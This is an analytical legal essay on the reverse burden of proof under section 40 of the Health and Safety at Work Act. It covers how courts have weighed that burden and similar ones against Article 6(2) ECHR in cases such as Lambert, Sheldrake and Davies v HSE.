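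HSE tried to block the *Nelson* argument in *R v HTM* (2006). HTM managed traffic during roadworks on the A66, using telescopic towers 9.1 metres tall. Brazier (2006), in *Employers not liable for unforseeable events*, relays an account of the accident in which 20,000-volt cables dipped to 7.5 metres above the ground. Two employees moved a tower without lowering it, which HTM said was against their instructions, and died when it touched the cables. HTM wanted to tell the jury that it had trained and instructed the men and could not have foreseen what they did.

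HSE objected that foreseeability was irrelevant. It also relied on a 1999 regulation that stopped employers from using an employee's "act or default" as a defence. Most commentators thought this regulation had reversed *Nelson*, according to CMS's note on the case, *Health and Safety at Work Act*. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. Foreseeability was relevant because how likely workers are to ignore an instruction affects the size of the risk, and the *Edwards* test requires an estimate of that risk. The regulation applied only to defences, and the court held that "so far as is reasonably practicable" is part of the duty itself. Lord Reid had said much the same in his *Nimmo* dissent to argue that the employer should not bear the burden of proof, but section 40 kept that burden on HTM.

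The ruling only allowed HTM to put its evidence before a jury. The strength of such evidence depends on whether the employer could have foreseen the worker's act. At East Riding Sacks, another of the companies in Kingsley Napley's round-up, workers routinely climbed over handrails to clear blockages without their managers' knowledge. One worker fell to his death, and the company pleaded guilty. Supervision ought to reveal a habit like this, though a single reckless act may be unforeseeable. CMS expected *HTM* to change the outcome of only a few cases, because HSE can usually point to management failings that preceded the worker's mistake.

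Some defendants win. A gardener called Mr Marsden was spraying herbicide on Mr and Mrs Prest's estate in Monmouthshire when a quad bike carrying a spray tank crushed him. The prosecution charged the couple personally under sections 3 and 4 of the Act. According to Hubbard's *Health & Safety Duties in Focus*, the jury had to consider whether the gardening was part of the Prests' farming business, as the prosecution said, or concerned only their home. It also had to consider whether they had done what was reasonably practicable, since the prosecution alleged that they had failed to provide protective equipment and adequate training.

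The jury acquitted them both, but we cannot tell why from the verdict. If the jurors were not sure that the work belonged to the business, the prosecution had failed to prove its part of the case, and the jurors did not need to consider section 40. If they were sure, the Prests must have persuaded the jury that they had done enough. *R v Prest and Prest* is therefore weak evidence that defendants can discharge the burden.

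### What the conviction figures leave out

At its annual general meeting in July 2026, HSE reported 250 prosecutions over the previous 12 months, with a conviction rate of 88% and fines of £34.5 million, according to the law firm Gordons in *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). For 2024/25, HSE reported 246 prosecutions and a conviction rate of 96%. If the rate refers to whole cases, about 30 ended without a conviction in the latest period, up from about ten in 2024/25. The British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* (2023) counts 361 prosecutions in 2018/19, before the pandemic, and 216 in 2022/23, when the conviction rate was 94%.

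Such high rates don't prove that the reverse burden makes acquittal nearly impossible, because they include guilty pleas, and most defendants plead guilty. In Kingsley Napley's round-up, nearly every defendant in the cases from January to July 2025 did so. When a defendant pleads guilty, no jury has to decide whether the employer met its burden. Some prosecutions also concern duties to which section 40 does not apply, and some trials are decided on another issue, as *Prest* may have been.

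The burden of proof may also affect how employers plead. An employer whose evidence would probably leave a jury undecided has a fair chance of acquittal if the prosecution carries the burden, but would probably be convicted under section 40. If its lawyers advise it to plead guilty for that reason, and it does, section 40 has determined the outcome, but the statistics count the case as an ordinary guilty plea. The conviction rate therefore doesn't show how often this happens.

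Contested cases are not much more informative. In March 2023 a jury in Grimsby unanimously convicted a pipeline company of two offences under the Act, as the Court of Appeal's *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024) records. Even a unanimous verdict does not show how likely the jurors thought it was that doing more was reasonably practicable. A researcher would need to know that to count the cases that section 40 decides.

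Section 40 may have contributed to the split verdict in one trial in the 2025 round-up. After a patient killed herself on a psychiatric ward, a jury acquitted the North East London NHS Foundation Trust of corporate manslaughter, where the prosecution had the whole burden of proof, but convicted it under section 3. However, corporate manslaughter is also much harder to prove than exposure to a risk, because it requires a gross breach of duty that caused the death. The same jury also convicted the ward manager under section 7, even though the prosecution had to prove that he failed to take reasonable care.

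## When does the right to a fair trial allow a reverse burden?

Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a reverse burden if it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than it needs to. Judges decide this separately for each statute. On the same day in October 2004, the House of Lords upheld a legal burden on a motorist accused of being drunk in charge of a car but lightened the burden on people accused of belonging to a terrorist organisation. These decisions depend mainly on what the prosecution must prove before the burden shifts, how easily the defendant can prove the rest, the penalty, the danger Parliament had in mind, and whether an evidential burden would work just as well.

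### The first tests

English judges usually start from *Salabiaku v France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1988. Salabiaku went to the airport to collect what he said was a parcel of food from Africa. When he could not find it, staff showed him a locked trunk and advised him to leave it alone. He took it, and it contained cannabis. French customs law presumed that a person in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for smuggling them.

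The Strasbourg court found no breach of Article 6(2). It said that every legal system has presumptions of fact or law, but that in criminal cases a state must confine them "within reasonable limits" that reflect what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The Court of Appeal's *Matthews, R. v* (2003) quotes the passage, as do most of the later English cases. The passage identifies the factors a judge should weigh but gives no guidance on how much weight each should get.

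In *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Lee Kwong-kut* (1993), the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, asked the more practical question of whether the prosecution still has to prove the essential ingredients of the offence. If it does, a court can more readily accept that the defendant must prove an exception. According to the case digest *Webster v Regina*, the Privy Council also warned against imposing "rigid and inflexible standards" on a legislature trying to solve difficult social problems.

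This question is difficult because, as in *Nimmo*, the same fact can be drafted as part of the offence or as part of a defence. Glover (2006), in *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof*, repeats an old illustration from the legal scholar Julius Stone. "All animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "all animals which are not gorillas have four legs", but only the first treats gorillas as an exception.

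In *R v DPP, ex parte Kebilene* (1999), defendants on terrorism charges challenged the decision to prosecute them. The House of Lords held that they could not do so by judicial review, so it did not have to decide whether the reverse burden they faced was lawful. But Lord Hope adopted three questions that a barrister in the case had suggested, and later courts have used them repeatedly. What must the prosecution prove before the burden passes to the defendant? Must the defendant then prove something difficult, or something that he knows or can readily find out? What threat to society does the provision address?

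*Kebilene* also led to a change in terrorism law. In the court below, Lord Bingham had no doubt that a legal burden on a matter central to such a serious charge would breach Article 6. On appeal, several Law Lords suggested that courts might have to treat such burdens as evidential once the Human Rights Act was in force. Parliament then provided in section 118 of the Terrorism Act 2000 that a number of terrorism defences would impose only an evidential burden.

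### Drugs and knives

None of Lord Hope's questions mentions the penalty, but it mattered a great deal in *Lambert*. Lambert's bag held two kilograms of cocaine, and the maximum sentence for possessing it with intent to supply was life imprisonment. The prosecution had to prove only that he had the bag and knew it contained something. He then had to prove that he did not know it contained drugs.

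Lord Steyn accepted that there was good reason to put some burden on the defendant, because sophisticated smugglers could otherwise cause the police problems. But he thought the state also had to show that only a legal burden would solve those problems, which it had not done. An evidential burden would already make a man caught with two kilograms of cocaine point to some evidence that somebody had duped him. Under a legal burden, he could go to prison for life even if the jury thought his story as likely to be true as false.

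Lord Hutton disagreed, because he thought some guilty couriers would escape conviction if they carried only an evidential burden. He relied on an older judgment in which Lord Pearce said that innocent people could satisfy a jury of their innocence on the balance of probabilities. That is optimistic, because a courier tricked by a smuggler may have only his own word to offer, and the smuggler is unlikely to come to court to support it. Lord Clyde, who agreed with Lord Steyn, said that if the courts had to err, they should let the guilty go free rather than convict the innocent.

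The courts soon made clear that *Lambert* did not protect every defendant. Section 139 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to carry most knives in public unless the defendant proves a good reason. In November 2000 police searched a man called Matthews at a bus stop and found a knife with a blade of about two and a half inches. He said he had taken it to a friend's flat to cut some lino, but she was out, and he was on his way back. A jury convicted him by ten votes to two.

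While his appeal was pending, the Divisional Court upheld the same burden in *Lynch v DPP*, and the Court of Appeal reached the same result in *Matthews*. In *Lynch*, Lord Justice Pill distinguished *Lambert* mainly by what the prosecution had to prove. A drugs courier might not know what was in his bag, but under section 139 the prosecution must show that the defendant knew he had the knife. The defendant then has to prove only his reason for carrying it. Pill also expected that in most cases the court would judge whether the reason was a good one without relying on the burden of proof. He gave a little weight to the sentence being shorter than in *Lambert*.

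### How far should judges trust Parliament?

*R v Johnstone* (2003) showed that a court may accept a legal burden even when the penalty is severe. Johnstone had made counterfeit CDs and was charged with unauthorised use of a trade mark, which carries up to ten years in prison. A defendant has a defence if he reasonably believed that he was not infringing a registered mark. The House of Lords said, in obiter remarks, that he must prove this.

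Lord Nicholls began with a paradox that the South African judge Albie Sachs had described. When a crime is more serious, the public has a greater need to see guilty people convicted, but an innocent defendant also needs more protection. Lord Nicholls concluded that a court should look for "a compelling reason" why it is fair to deny a defendant the normal protection, and that the reason must be stronger when the punishment is heavier.

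Lord Nicholls found enough reasons in *Johnstone* to justify a reverse burden. People who deal in branded goods know that fakes are common, and they can protect themselves by using reputable suppliers and keeping records. The trader is also the person who knows why he thought the goods were genuine. Counterfeiting was also a large problem. In *R v S* (2002), an earlier trade mark case whose reasoning Lord Nicholls largely adopted, the Court of Appeal had noted a government estimate that counterfeiting and similar offences cost the economy £9 billion a year.

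*Johnstone* also gave more weight than *Lambert* to Parliament's choice. In *Johnstone*, Lord Nicholls thought that Parliament had the main responsibility for deciding how to tackle social problems, and that a court should overrule it only if it had clearly attached too little importance to the defendant's rights. In *Lambert*, Lord Steyn had required the state to justify the burden and show that a lighter one would not be enough. A judge who was unsure whether a burden was necessary would probably uphold it on Lord Nicholls's approach and read it down on Lord Steyn's.

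The Court of Appeal tried to settle the matter in *Attorney General's Reference No 1 of 2004*, when five judges led by Lord Woolf sat in April 2004 to give criminal courts guidance on reverse burdens (LCCSA, *Attorney General's Reference (No.1 of 2004)*, 2004). They saw a significant difference of emphasis between the two cases and told judges to prefer *Johnstone*. They favoured reverse burdens that left the prosecution to prove the essential ingredients of the offence and concerned facts the defendant knew, and told courts to assume that Parliament would not have reversed the burden without a good reason.

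The assumption that Parliament carefully weighed the presumption of innocence is hard to defend for older statutes. Before 1998 Parliament often put the burden of proof on defendants without debating what this meant for the presumption, as the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth objected in his comments on *Johnstone*. A judge who makes this assumption may be deferring to a decision that nobody consciously made.

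The House of Lords returned to the subject six months later in *Sheldrake v DPP*. Lord Bingham said that the earlier cases were both authoritative and did not conflict, and that they differed in emphasis because their subjects differed. But he rejected the assumption in Lord Woolf's guidance because it gave too much weight to the statute and too little to the presumption of innocence. In a passage quoted by the Human Rights Law Centre, he said that a court decides only whether the burden Parliament enacted "unjustifiably infringes the presumption of innocence", never whether a defendant should carry one. On this view, judges may not strike down a burden just because they would have written the law differently, but they must examine Parliament's reasons for themselves.

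### Two appeals, two answers

*Sheldrake* combined two appeals. The first began with a conviction in June 2001 (Fitzpatrick, 2005, *Reverse Burden and Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights*). Sheldrake had been in charge of a car after drinking more than the legal limit, an offence with a maximum sentence of three months in prison. He had a defence if he could prove there was no likelihood of his driving while still over the limit. The magistrates decided he had not proved this. According to LCCSA, they thought the cold weather and his failure to arrange another way home could have made him more likely to drive.

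The Divisional Court read the burden down to an evidential one. It reasoned that the law was aimed at drunk people who were likely to drive, so Sheldrake had to disprove part of the offence. The House of Lords unanimously restored the legal burden. Lord Bingham noted that an Act of 1872 had punished being drunk in charge of a carriage, horse, cattle or steam engine without mentioning the likelihood of driving, and that Parliament had added the defence only in 1956. Lord Carswell considered it antisocial simply to be in charge of a car while drunk. A defendant who fails to prove the defence has therefore still done something wrong, and he knows better than anybody else whether he meant to drive.

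The second appeal, *Attorney General's Reference No 4 of 2002*, concerned a man acquitted of belonging, and professing to belong, to Hamas. Under section 11 of the Terrorism Act 2000, membership of a banned organisation carried up to ten years in prison. A defendant had a defence if he proved that the organisation was not banned when he joined and that he had taken no part in its activities since the ban. Section 118 did not make this burden of proof evidential, so Parliament evidently meant it to be a legal one.

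The Lords nevertheless read it down, by three votes to two. Lord Bingham thought the offence extraordinarily broad. It could catch someone who had joined as an immature teenager, or someone who had joined in a country where the group was legal and did not know that Britain had banned it. Such a person might have done nothing blameworthy. He would also struggle to prove that he had stayed out of the group's activities, because terrorist organisations do not keep minutes and other members would be unlikely to testify for him. Lord Bingham accepted that the state has a strong interest in preventing terrorism, but this did not excuse it from giving defendants a fair trial.

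### Burdens that later courts cut back

Since *Sheldrake*, courts have read down several more burdens, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with the length of the sentence. In *R v Keogh* (2007), a Crown servant was charged under the Official Secrets Act 1989 with making a damaging disclosure. The Act required him to prove that he neither knew nor had reasonable cause to believe that the disclosure would be damaging. The Court of Appeal reduced this to an evidential burden, because the prosecution could usually use the nature of the document and the defendant's job to show what he must have realised.

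*DPP v Wright* (2009) concerned the Hunting Act 2004, which makes it an offence, punishable only by a fine, to hunt wild mammals with dogs. One of the Act's exemptions allows a person to flush out a fox with no more than two dogs if he has permission to use the land, has a suitable purpose such as protecting livestock, and takes reasonable steps to have the fox shot as soon as possible. The prosecution argued that Mr Wright had to prove his hunting met these conditions, because otherwise the Act would be almost impossible to enforce.

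The High Court wrote in its judgment, published by The National Archives, that a legal burden would be "oppressive, disproportionate, unfair, and in particular unnecessary". The prosecution has to disprove only one condition to win, and it usually knows which one to dispute. It could show, for example, that nobody with a gun was nearby. But the defendant might struggle to prove, months later, that he had taken reasonable steps to have a particular fox shot. Section 40 requires similar proof from employers, but it does so expressly, unlike this part of the Hunting Act.

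The court was also not persuaded that a defendant charged with a minor offence needs less protection. The public loses less when someone guilty of a minor offence escapes conviction, so the case for a reverse burden is weaker too.

*R v Webster* (2010) shows that a reverse burden can become unlawful over time. According to Mondaq's *What Webster means for prosecutions under the Bribery Act*, the case involved a businessman and a council employee. The jury acquitted the defendant on three of four charges and convicted him by a majority on the other, which concerned a £100 cash gift. A 1916 statute presumed that such a gift was corrupt unless the defendant proved otherwise.

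The Court of Appeal accepted that the rule had been a proportionate response to the suspected corruption of public servants during the First World War. By 2010 it was no longer necessary, so the court read it down and allowed the appeal. A government that wants to keep a reverse burden may therefore have to justify it with current evidence, even if Parliament had good reasons for introducing it.

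### How the factors compare

The table sets out the facts of seven cases under the factors that the judges used. The entries on ease of proof involve some judgment, because the same fact can be much easier for one defendant to prove than for another.

| Case | What the prosecution must prove first | How easily the defendant can prove the rest | Maximum penalty | Danger addressed | Would an evidential burden do? | Burden allowed |
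|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lambert* (drugs) | He had the bag and knew it contained something | Hard, if somebody duped him | Life | Drug trafficking | Yes | Evidential |
| *Lynch* (knives) | He knowingly had the knife in public | Easy: he knows his own reason | 2 years | Knives on the streets | No | Legal |
| *Johnstone* (fake goods) | Unauthorised use of a trade mark | Fairly easy, with good records | 10 years | Counterfeiting | No | Legal |
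| *Sheldrake* (drunk in charge) | He was in charge of a car while over the limit | Fairly easy: he knows his plans | 3 months | Deaths and injuries on the roads | No | Legal |
| *Reference No 4 of 2002* (terrorism) | He belonged, or professed to belong, to a banned group | Hard: few records or witnesses | 10 years | Terrorism | Yes | Evidential |
| *Wright* (hunting) | He hunted a wild mammal with a dog | Mixed: some conditions are hard | Fine | Cruelty to wild mammals | Yes | Evidential |
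| *Webster* (corruption) | A public contractor, or would-be contractor, gave a public employee a gift | Mixed: he knows his motive but may struggle to prove it | 7 years | Corruption of public servants | Yes, by 2010 | Evidential |

The penalty does not reliably predict whether the courts will allow a legal burden. Two of the offences are punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the courts allowed a legal burden for only one of them. The hunter risked only a fine but received more protection than the counterfeiter. The scale of the danger does not explain the results either, since terrorism is the gravest threat in the table and the courts did not allow a legal burden for it.

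The column on whether an evidential burden would be enough matches the results exactly because a judge who decides that it is enough has more or less decided the case. A lawyer who wants to predict the result therefore has to look at the earlier columns.

Ease of proof is a better guide, especially when considered alongside what the prosecution must prove first. In *Lambert*, *Wright*, *Webster* and the terrorism case, the prosecution's facts might describe an entirely innocent person, such as somebody carrying a bag for a friend, chasing rabbits on his own land, giving a present or joining a club that was then legal. Sheldrake, however, was already at fault for being drunk in charge of a car. The knife cases fit less neatly. A carpet fitter with a knife in his pocket has done nothing wrong, although he can easily explain why he has it.

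### Circus posters and unpaid tax

Courts have recently applied the same test to businesses. In *Euro Wines* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a trader facing a penalty over unpaid alcohol duty could be required to prove that the duty had been paid. It noted that traders know how important duty is in their business, that evasion is an old and expensive problem, and that a trader who had made proper checks could rely on a defence of reasonable excuse.

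In *Fantasia Productions Ltd v London Borough of Redbridge* (2026), the High Court held that a travelling circus had to prove that it had permission to display its posters, and that this did not breach Article 6. The circus's director had put up the posters on park railings and outside a police station. He said that a park ranger and a police officer had given him permission, but he had kept no record. The offence of displaying an unauthorised advertisement carries only a fine.

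On penalty alone, *Fantasia* should have been decided the same way as *Wright*, and neither statute expressly placed the burden on the defendant. The difference was how hard each side would find it to prove the point. To show that nobody had agreed to the posters, the council might have had to question every person entitled to give permission. The circus only had to write down a name and some contact details when it asked for permission. A business that can easily record its compliance at the time therefore has a weaker objection to the burden later.

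The Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Sintra Global and Malde* (2025) calls *Sheldrake* "the leading case" on reverse burdens in criminal proceedings, but the dispute in *Sintra* is about tax penalties. HMRC, the tax authority, estimated that Sintra Global, a Panamanian alcohol trader, had failed to pay £8.9 million of VAT, and it imposed a penalty of the same amount. The company denies that it owed any VAT. Two tribunals held that HMRC had to prove the tax was due, but the Court of Appeal put the burden on the taxpayer. RPC's *Court of Appeal considers burden of proof in penalty appeals* explains that both sides accepted that Article 6 did not apply to the tax assessments themselves.

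The European Court of Human Rights treats some tax penalties as criminal for the purposes of Article 6, even when national law calls them civil. But in *Jussila v Finland* (2006), it said that these penalties differ from "the hard core of criminal law" and need not always attract Article 6's full protection. The UK Supreme Court heard the taxpayers' appeal in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (Respondent) v Sintra Global Inc* (2026) on 2 and 3 November 2026 and had not published a judgment by 5 December. Its ruling may clarify how much of a penalty case Article 6(2) covers, but the court could decide the appeal without changing the *Sheldrake* test for ordinary criminal charges.

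## Why did the Court of Appeal uphold section 40 in Davies?

The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, also known as *R v Davies*, in December 2002. It accepted that the section could lead jurors to convict someone they thought might be innocent. But it considered this fair to people who run businesses, and feared that HSE would struggle to enforce the Act if employers carried only an evidential burden. The court gave five reasons, some of which remain more persuasive than others.

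### The ruling in Klockner Moeller

In *Lambert* the House of Lords had read the word "prove" in the drugs legislation as imposing only an evidential burden. Section 40 uses the same word, so employers could argue that it should be read the same way. Judge Robertshaw accepted that argument in the Crown Court on 17 May 2002, in *HSE v Klockner Moeller Limited*, when he ruled before the trial on how he should direct the jury. The case concerned section 6 of the Act, which covers people who make or supply equipment for use at work.

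CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* sets out Judge Robertshaw's reasoning. He considered failing to take reasonably practicable steps to be the "very essence and substance" of the offence. If section 40 had its ordinary meaning, the prosecution would have to prove only formal and uncontroversial matters, and the company would have to establish its innocence. He accepted that the interest in preventing accidents could justify some interference with the presumption of innocence, but he was not persuaded that there was any "pressing social need" for that much interference.

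Judge Robertshaw was content for employers to keep the burden in claims for compensation, but thought the rules should be different when the outcome was punishment. In *Nimmo*, Lord Reid and Lord Pearson had assumed that the burden should be the same in both kinds of case. Judge Robertshaw also noticed that the prosecution had already listed, in some detail, the steps it thought the company should have taken. He saw no injustice in making the prosecution prove what it was "prepared and able to allege with such particularity".

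HSE intended to appeal, and CMS expected that if the ruling stood, prosecutors would have to prepare and disclose much more evidence. But a Crown Court ruling does not bind other Crown Court judges, and a judge in Sheffield took the opposite view in the trial of David Janway Davies.

### The accident and the trial

Davies ran a plant-hire firm. According to CMS, he was working on a truck when he told a self-employed subcontractor that there was no more work for him and that he could go home. Davies then shouted to an employee to bring a JCB digger down to the workshop and park it close by. The employee reversed towards the truck with a restricted view behind him, and the JCB fatally crushed the subcontractor between the two vehicles.

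The subcontractor was not an employee, so the charge was under section 3. Davies argued that his shouted instruction and the JCB's flashing lights should have alerted the man to the danger, and that he had therefore done all that was reasonably practicable. The judge directed the jury that Davies had to prove this on the balance of probabilities. The jury convicted him, and he had to pay a £15,000 fine and £22,544.32 in prosecution costs. He appealed on the burden of proof.

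The direction could have affected the verdict. A jury might think that a shout and some flashing lights were probably not enough, but still not be sure that a small firm could reasonably have done more for one short manoeuvre in its own yard.

### How the court approached the question

Lord Justice Tuckey gave the judgment. He first held that the words "it shall be for the accused to prove" clearly imposed a legal burden. He then accepted much of what Judge Robertshaw had said about the offence. An employer commits it by breaching a qualified duty, so section 40 makes "some inroad into the presumption of innocence". The court was troubled that a jury could convict despite a reasonable doubt, and thought this mattered more than whether the defendant was disproving part of the offence. The state therefore had to show that the inroad was justified and no greater than necessary. In deciding this,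 the court would pay "due regard" to Parliament's choice.

The nursing-home company in *AH Ltd* later attacked both steps. Its barrister pointed out that Lord Justice Tuckey treated reasonable practicability as part of the offence, then called it a "defence" throughout his discussion of proportionality. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the inconsistency probably did not affect the result, because the risk of convicting someone despite a doubt is the same under either label. The barrister also argued that the House of Lords had disapproved of "due regard" in *Sheldrake*. But Lord Bingham rejected a stronger idea there, that courts should assume Parliament had a good reason for reversing the burden, whereas the court in *Davies* had left it to the state to supply the reason.

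Lord Justice Tuckey also drew on European law. A 1989 directive made employers responsible for their workers' safety in every aspect of work, and it did not require member states to excuse employers even for unforeseeable accidents. Parliament could therefore have imposed a harsher rule, with no allowance for what was reasonably practicable. This makes section 40 look lenient, but it does not answer Davies's objection. Parliament had chosen to punish only people who could reasonably have done more, so it still needed a reason to let a jury convict a man without being sure that he was one of them.

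To find out whether there was such a reason, the court asked Lord Hope's three questions from *Kebilene*: what the prosecution must prove first, how hard the rest is for the defendant to prove, and what threat the law addresses. The Court of Appeal in *AH Ltd* summarised the conclusions as five reasons:

1. The Act is regulatory and protects people's health and safety, and those who owe its duties have chosen to run the activity and must be taken to have accepted its controls.
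2. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed the duty and breached the safety standard, which under section 3 means exposing somebody to a risk.
3. The defendant knows the facts that would support his case.
4. If the defendant carried only an evidential burden, the trial would focus on what the regulator said he should have done. The prosecution might also face considerable difficulties in complicated cases where only the defendant had the expertise.
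5. The defendant could not go to prison.

CMS also lists five reasons in its note on *Davies*, but it treats the Act's purpose and the defendant's choice as separate reasons and leaves out the focus of the trial.

### The Act's purpose and the choice to do business

Article 6(2) allows a reverse burden only in pursuit of a legitimate aim, so the appeal would have succeeded if the Act had no protective purpose. But that purpose does not justify a reverse burden by itself. The company in *AH Ltd* pointed out that 160,597 people were injured in road accidents in 2018, yet prosecutors carry the legal burden when they charge someone with causing death by dangerous driving.

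The court therefore also relied on who the defendants were. It said that they were not "unengaged or disinterested members of the public" (quoted in Verrico, 2023, *Understanding the reverse burden of proof*). It supported this with a distinction between regulatory offences and truly criminal ones, taken from the Canadian Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *R v Wholesale Travel Group*. The distinction allowed the court to treat *Lambert* as a different kind of case.

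The House of Lords later supported this reasoning in *Chargot*. Lord Hope thought employers were like the traders in *Johnstone*, who could be expected to take some care over where their goods came from, and unlike a drugs courier, who might have no idea what he was carrying. He said employers could be expected to accept the principles behind their duties and "to have the means of fulfilling that responsibility". *Chargot* contains little more analysis of the point. A New Zealand criminal law blog post, *Don't mention rights* (2008), described the approach as "almost casual" and refreshing.

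The comparison with *Johnstone* is less close than Lord Hope suggested. A trader accused of selling fakes has to prove what he reasonably believed. Davies had to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable, and he could have sincerely believed this and still been wrong. The company in *AH Ltd* made a similar point, but the court did not deal with it.

### Lord Hope's doubt about paragraph 26

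Judge Robertshaw had thought that section 40 left the prosecution with almost nothing to prove. The Court of Appeal disagreed in paragraph 26 of *Davies*, apparently the passage quoted in the case summary *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*. It said that proving the duty and the breach was "not a formality" and that either might be in real dispute, "for example where the cause of an accident is unknown or debatable". The court added that the defence was flexible, because the Act did not restrict how a defendant could show he had done what was reasonably practicable.

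This reason was meant to reassure defendants that they would not have to justify themselves until the prosecution had proved something substantial. It did little to help Davies, because the man crushed by the reversing digger had plainly been exposed to a risk.

In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said that the Court of Appeal had decided *Davies* correctly, "essentially for the right reasons". But he had difficulty with paragraph 26 of the *Davies* judgment, particularly its third sentence, which seems to be the one about accidents of unknown cause. The facts of *Chargot* explain his difficulty, since nobody ever found out why Shaun Riley's dumper truck tipped over. If an unknown cause could leave doubt about whether the employer had breached the safety standard, the companies could have argued that the prosecution had not proved its part of the case.

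Lord Hope held instead that an injury at work "demonstrates that the employer failed to ensure" the person's safety. He added, in the passage that Green quotes, that the effect of the reverse burden "must be understood against that background". When an employee has been hurt, the prosecution's task is therefore close to the formality that Judge Robertshaw described. The reassurance in paragraph 26 matters more when nobody has been hurt, or when it is seriously disputed whether the danger was more than trivial, as it was in *Porter*.

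This ought to make section 40 harder to justify, because the defendant has to disprove whatever the prosecution no longer has to prove. Lord Hope drew the opposite conclusion. He seems to have thought that an injury shows something has gone wrong, so it is fair to ask the employer to explain itself. That is persuasive when, as in Riley's case, the employer had provided no training and carried out no risk assessment, but less so after a freak accident. In any event, he upheld the burden "for the other reasons" in *Davies*, so the result does not depend on paragraph 26.

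### What the defendant knows

The court expected the burden to be manageable because the defendant would know the facts himself. Lord Justice Tuckey said that after an accident nobody else would really know which precautions the defendant had taken, or when. The decision would be much harder to defend without this reason, because courts have usually read a burden down when an innocent defendant would struggle to discharge it, as they did in *Wright* and in the terrorism appeal heard with *Sheldrake*.

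### Would an evidential burden change the focus of the trial?

The court thought Parliament had intended a trial to be about what the defendant had done or ought to have done. It feared that if the defendant bore only an evidential burden, the argument would instead be about the regulator's proposals.

The court had a point, because the Act leaves employers to choose their own precautions. Suppose HSE had said Davies should have fitted a camera to the JCB, and he produced evidence that a camera would have cost far too much. If he carried only an evidential burden, he would have a good chance of acquittal because the prosecution had picked the wrong precaution. That would be so even if, before calling for the JCB, he could simply have checked that the subcontractor had left. Under section 40, Davies has to show that he could not reasonably have done anything more, including checking the yard.

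In practice, however, prosecutors nearly always say which precautions were missing. Judge Robertshaw had noticed this seven months before *Davies*, and the company in *AH Ltd* developed the point in 2021. It said that prosecutors inevitably tell the jury what further steps the defendant should have taken, and routinely cross-examine defendants about why they did not take them. In virtually every case, both sides call experts on what was reasonably practicable. Its own case, over the scalding bath, was typical in this respect. The company concluded that an evidential burden would not change the focus of the trial at all.

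HSE's own guidance supports the company. It advises prosecutors to rebut the section 40 defence in advance, and HSE's *Evidential stage* warns the officials who approve prosecutions that they may need more evidence for a "reasonably practicable" duty than for an absolute one. Prosecutors would not need the extra evidence if they could safely leave the whole subject to the defence. Since *Davies*, HSE has also introduced notices of contravention, which an inspector can issue only if satisfied that reasonably practicable measures were not in place. The director charged alongside the company in *AH Ltd* relied on these notices, but the court doubted that they were relevant, because HSE can prosecute without issuing one. The notices still show that inspectors often decide what was missing long before a trial.

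Trials already focus largely on what the prosecution says was missing, so the fear that they would lose their focus is unconvincing. But naming a precaution is much easier than making a jury sure that it was reasonably practicable. The prosecution in *AH Ltd* could say that a better valve would have prevented the death, and under section 40 it would still win if the jury could not decide whether fitting and servicing such valves throughout the home was worth the cost. Even the company claimed only that placing the legal burden on the prosecution "would not inevitably" prevent it from proving its case, which allows that it sometimes would.

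Prosecutors also name precautions by choice, and *Chargot* does not require them to when an employee has been injured. The lack of a requirement matters most when nobody saw the accident and investigators cannot say which of several precautions would have prevented it.

The other half of the court's argument, about complicated cases, is stronger. If only the defendant understands a process, HSE may be unable to say what a safer version would look like, let alone prove that it was practicable. Accounts of the judgment differ on how far the court took this. The summary in *AH Ltd* mentions "considerable difficulties" for the prosecution, while CMS writes that enforcement in complex cases "might become impossible". A digest of the Times law report, also titled *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, says that enforcement would be impossible without the reverse burden. The "considerable difficulties"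 version is the easiest to defend, because HSE had specified the missing steps in *Klockner Moeller*.

*Davies* was not a complicated case, however, and nobody needed special expertise to suggest checking that the yard was clear. The court relied on the difficulty of some prosecutions to justify a burden that applies in all of them. One could argue in its defence that judges cannot easily tell simple cases from complicated ones before a trial. But the argument then rests on the defendant's superior knowledge, which the court had already counted as a separate reason. The decision in *Davies* could still be justified without the claim about the focus of the trial, if the point about knowledge is sound.

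The Court of Appeal did not test any of this in *AH Ltd*. It held that Lord Hope's approval of *Davies* was binding, even though his remarks were arguably obiter, and it refused permission to appeal. Any challenge to the five reasons will probably have to go to the Supreme Court.

### The absence of prison

Lord Justice Tuckey called the fact that Davies could not be imprisoned "undoubtedly an important factor" in deciding whether Parliament had struck the right balance. A wrong verdict would have had less serious consequences than in *Lambert*, where the defendant had faced a possible life sentence. The absence of imprisonment is the only one of the five reasons that Parliament could remove just by changing the penalty, and Parliament did so in the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope took account of that change and still thought the burden proportionate.

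## Does the reasoning survive now that individuals can be imprisoned?

The rule has survived, but no appeal court has explained in any detail why prison makes no difference to it. The House of Lords mentioned the 2008 change in penalties only briefly when it approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal held that it had to follow that approval. A court that considered the question afresh might well reach the same result, because judges have accepted legal burdens for offences with equal or longer maximum sentences. But it would have to give reasons that the earlier judgments do not contain.

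### What the 2008 Act changed

Until 2009, an employer that breached the general duties risked only a fine, which was capped at £20,000 in the lower courts and unlimited in the Crown Court. The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 added a new table of penalties to the 1974 Act, *New Schedule 3A to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act*. Under that table, a person convicted in the Crown Court of breaching sections 2 to 6 can go to prison for up to two years. The 2008 Act did not change the burden of proof.

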